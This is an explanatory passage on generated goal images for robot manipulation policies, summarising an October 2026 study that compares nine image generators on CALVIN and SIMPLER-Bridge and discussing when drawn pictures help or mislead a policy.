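*Goal Images Are Control Targets*, from October 2026, tested whether the best image editor is also the best choice for drawing goal images. It compared nine generators, keeping two trained policies fixed and changing only the source of the goal images. The policy from GR-MG also receives the written instruction, while the one from GHIL-Glue receives only the image.

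Two of the nine generators were versions of the researchers' own method, SGE-Goal, which they built on two small, openly available editors from the FLUX family. It draws a goal image in three steps:

1. Ready-made detectors find the object named in the instruction and outline it.
2. A fine-tuned editor predicts where that object's outline will be after the task.
3. Another fine-tuned editor draws the finished scene, given both outlines.

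During training, the editor in step 3 pays a penalty for changing anything outside the outlines:

L_static = average of [(drawn image − original image) × (1 − M)]².

M is 1 inside either outline and 0 elsewhere. M resembles the masks described earlier, except that software paints it and its purpose is to keep the rest of the scene unchanged. The three steps take about 10.6 seconds on one graphics processor.

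The tests on CALVIN used 1,087 cases and chains of one to five steps. The researchers also tested the generators on SIMPLER-Bridge, a set of four single-step tasks with a different simulated robot. The figures are success rates.

| Source of the goal image | GR-MG policy, one step | GR-MG policy, five steps | GHIL-Glue policy, one step | SIMPLER-Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image of the result | 73.6% | not tested | 39.0% | not tested |
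| SGE-Goal on FLUX.1 Kontext | 73.1% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 8.3% |
| SGE-Goal on FLUX.2 klein | 71.8% | 17.3% | 22.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Clover | 63.2% | 1.9% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen Image Edit | 59.4% | 2.2% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| SuSIE's editor | 55.8% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| FLUX.2 klein, unmodified | 52.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
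| FLUX.1 Kontext, unmodified | 50.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

With the GR-MG policy, goal images from the better version of SGE-Goal worked almost as well on single steps as real images of the result. The policy completed the first step 73.1% of the time with SGE-Goal and 63.3% with Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google's commercial editor, but it completed all five steps about seven times as often with SGE-Goal. If every step had the same independent chance of success as the first, the rates over five steps would be 21% and 10%, only a twofold difference. Errors in the generated images probably account for much of the remaining gap. SGE-Goal draws each step's image from the previous drawing, so an object that drifts in one image is already misplaced in the next. The gap might be smaller if the robot started each drawing from a fresh camera view, as SuSIE does.

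Fine-tuning on CALVIN images alone doesn't explain the lead. At one step, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 50.3% before fine-tuning and 50.7% after fine-tuning without outlines. Adding the outline of the object's starting position raised this to 60.1%, and adding the outline of its destination raised it to 73.1%.

On SIMPLER-Bridge, Gemini scored highest, with 12 successes in 96 attempts (12.5%). The next-best score was 10 successes in 96 (10.4%). These low scores are weak evidence about drawn goals in general. *GIFT* reports 31.9% for SuSIE and 40.3% for GHIL-Glue on the same four tasks, but GHIL-Glue's policy with SuSIE's pictures scored only 7.3% in the October study. This is probably because the study gave the policy one picture per task, whereas both systems normally supply a new subgoal every few seconds. Using a single picture also puts SuSIE's editor at a disadvantage, because Black and colleagues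 trained it to draw the near future, not the end of a task.

### The right object matters more than a realistic picture

To find out why some pictures worked better, the researchers scored them automatically on 15 properties. They then calculated the correlation between the generators' ranking on each property and their ranking by success. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

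| Property of the picture | GR-MG policy | GHIL-Glue policy | SIMPLER-Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the right object | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Puts it in the right place | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Looks like a photograph | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Clover, a generator designed for robots, scored 0.014 out of 1 for photorealism, against 0.688 for Gemini, yet the two performed almost equally on single steps with the GR-MG policy. Putting objects in the right place evidently matters more to a policy than making the image realistic.

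Choosing and placing the right object can't be the whole explanation, though. SGE-Goal's better version and Gemini scored almost the same for choosing the right object (0.36 and 0.35) and for placing it (0.46 for both), but the GR-MG policy's average success over all chain lengths was 49.6% with SGE-Goal and 26.2% with Gemini. Rankings don't show the size of this gap because they record only which generator is ahead. Unrelated colour changes also correlated fairly strongly with success (0.59 to 0.78 in the three columns above), so they may account for part of the gap.

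Nine generators are a small sample, especially since two of them use the same method and two more are the unmodified editors that method starts from. Even so, the correlation for choosing the right object is unlikely to be a coincidence. With the GR-MG policy on single steps, fewer than one in a thousand random reshufflings of the generators gave a correlation as strong. Tests with a third policy, which the researchers trained themselves, also supported the result. All the tests took place in simulation, however. SIMPLER's results have tracked those of real robots well, but nobody has yet repeated this comparison on a physical arm.

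### Does the picture beat the sentence?

The October study also ran the GR-MG policy with and without a picture from SGE-Goal:

| Steps in a row | Picture and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 30.9% | 0.2% |

The picture clearly helped GR-MG, but it's less clear that pictures are better than text in general. GR-MG is designed to work with a picture, so removing the picture may put it in an unfamiliar situation. Without the picture, it succeeded on one step 59% of the time. If the steps were independent, that would give about 7% over five, but the observed rate was 0.2%. A policy trained on text alone might not get worse so sharply.

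A bad goal image can also be worse than none. On single steps, the GR-MG policy did worse with images from SuSIE's editor or either unmodified FLUX editor than with text alone. Images from Qwen Image Edit made almost no difference.

The third policy gave nearly the opposite result. The researchers fine-tuned Octo, an existing robot policy, on examples that each came with either a goal image or an instruction. On single steps, it succeeded in 36.2% of attempts when given a real image of the result and no text. When given the instruction and a generated image, it succeeded in 45.3% to 49.3%, depending on the generator. The policy had learned to rely on the instruction, and the image had little effect when it was given both.

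An older comparison is similarly mixed. In *MUTEX*, Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu (2023) trained one policy to accept goals as images, text, speech or video. On 100 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 61.6% of attempts with a goal image, 50.1% with a written description of the goal, and 59.2% with both. On a real robot, it succeeded in 62% of attempts with the image and 64% with the written description, a difference of one attempt in 50. The images showed real results in the same workspace as the task, so they could contain details that the text left out. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about images drawn by software.

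Likewise, in the π0.7 tests described earlier, generated subgoals helped with unusual instructions but made little difference on short new tasks. How much a picture helps depends on how well the policy can already follow the written instruction and on whether it has learned to use the picture.

### A picture of someone else's guess

When a user photographs the mug on the shelf, the photograph contains a decision about where it belongs. A drawn picture doesn't. Let u be what the user wants, o the robot's current view, l the instruction and g the drawn picture. The generator receives only o and l, so for anyone who already understands the instruction perfectly,

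P(u | o, l, g) = P(u | o, l).

The generated picture gives no new evidence about what the user wants. For example, if mugs stood to the right of vases in 60% of the relevant training videos, a generator that has learned those proportions will draw the mug on the right 60% of the time. A user who wants the mug on the left because she keeps her keys to the right of the vase will get the wrong picture more often than not. Nothing in the picture shows that she asked for the mug but the generator guessed which side to put it on.

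Pictures can still help because real policies don't interpret instructions perfectly. The generator has learned from the web and from videos what things look like and where people tend to put them, and the policy gets some of this knowledge through the picture. On the task of putting a crayon in a bowl, SuSIE always succeeded, while the instruction-only policy, which had learned only from robot data, never did. Other methods can supply such knowledge without a picture. RT-2-X, which also learned from web data, succeeded in 90% of attempts at the same task, and GRIF links words to visible changes without drawing anything.

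The drawn image also shows the mug at a particular spot, so the policy doesn't have to work out which object is the vase or how far away "beside" is. This was one of SuSIE's advantages over RT-2-X with the bell pepper, which RT-2-X never managed to put in either container.

A subgoal image also makes the next action easier to predict. The robot could follow the instruction by going around either side of the vase, but an image of the gripper on the left a second later allows only one route. The image generator therefore determines the route as well as the result, even though the user didn't mention the route or the need for care. GHIL-Glue's filter learns from its training examples to recognise progress rather than care, so it could score an image of the gripper shoving the vase aside as highly as one of the gripper going around it.

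Errors in the picture become false instructions. The failures listed in the October study include several kinds:

| Instruction or situation | What the generator did |
|---|---|
| Move a yellow duck, which is hidden in a box | Outlined a yellow pepper instead |
| Put a fork to the left of a pot | Placed the fork on the pot |
| Move a cloth to the left burner | Left it on the right burner |
| The robot has taken a blue block from a drawer | Drew a magenta block in its place |

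A policy trained by hindsight relabelling is poorly prepared for such errors because it learned from goal images in which the robot had caused nearly every change. If the generator draws the vase two centimetres further left, the policy may try to push it there. If the generator leaves the vase out, the image amounts to an instruction to remove it. SuSIE's policy tolerated invented objects in the background, but a vase beside the mug is harder to ignore. SGE-Goal's penalty discourages such changes, as long as the outlines are right.

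The user can catch some of these errors by looking at the picture before the robot moves. Her approval also adds information missing from the written instruction. Picking one of eight candidate pictures can settle up to three yes-or-no questions, such as which side of the vase, how close to it, and which way the handle points. This would be practical with GIFT, which draws one picture per task, but with SuSIE she would have to approve a new picture every few seconds.
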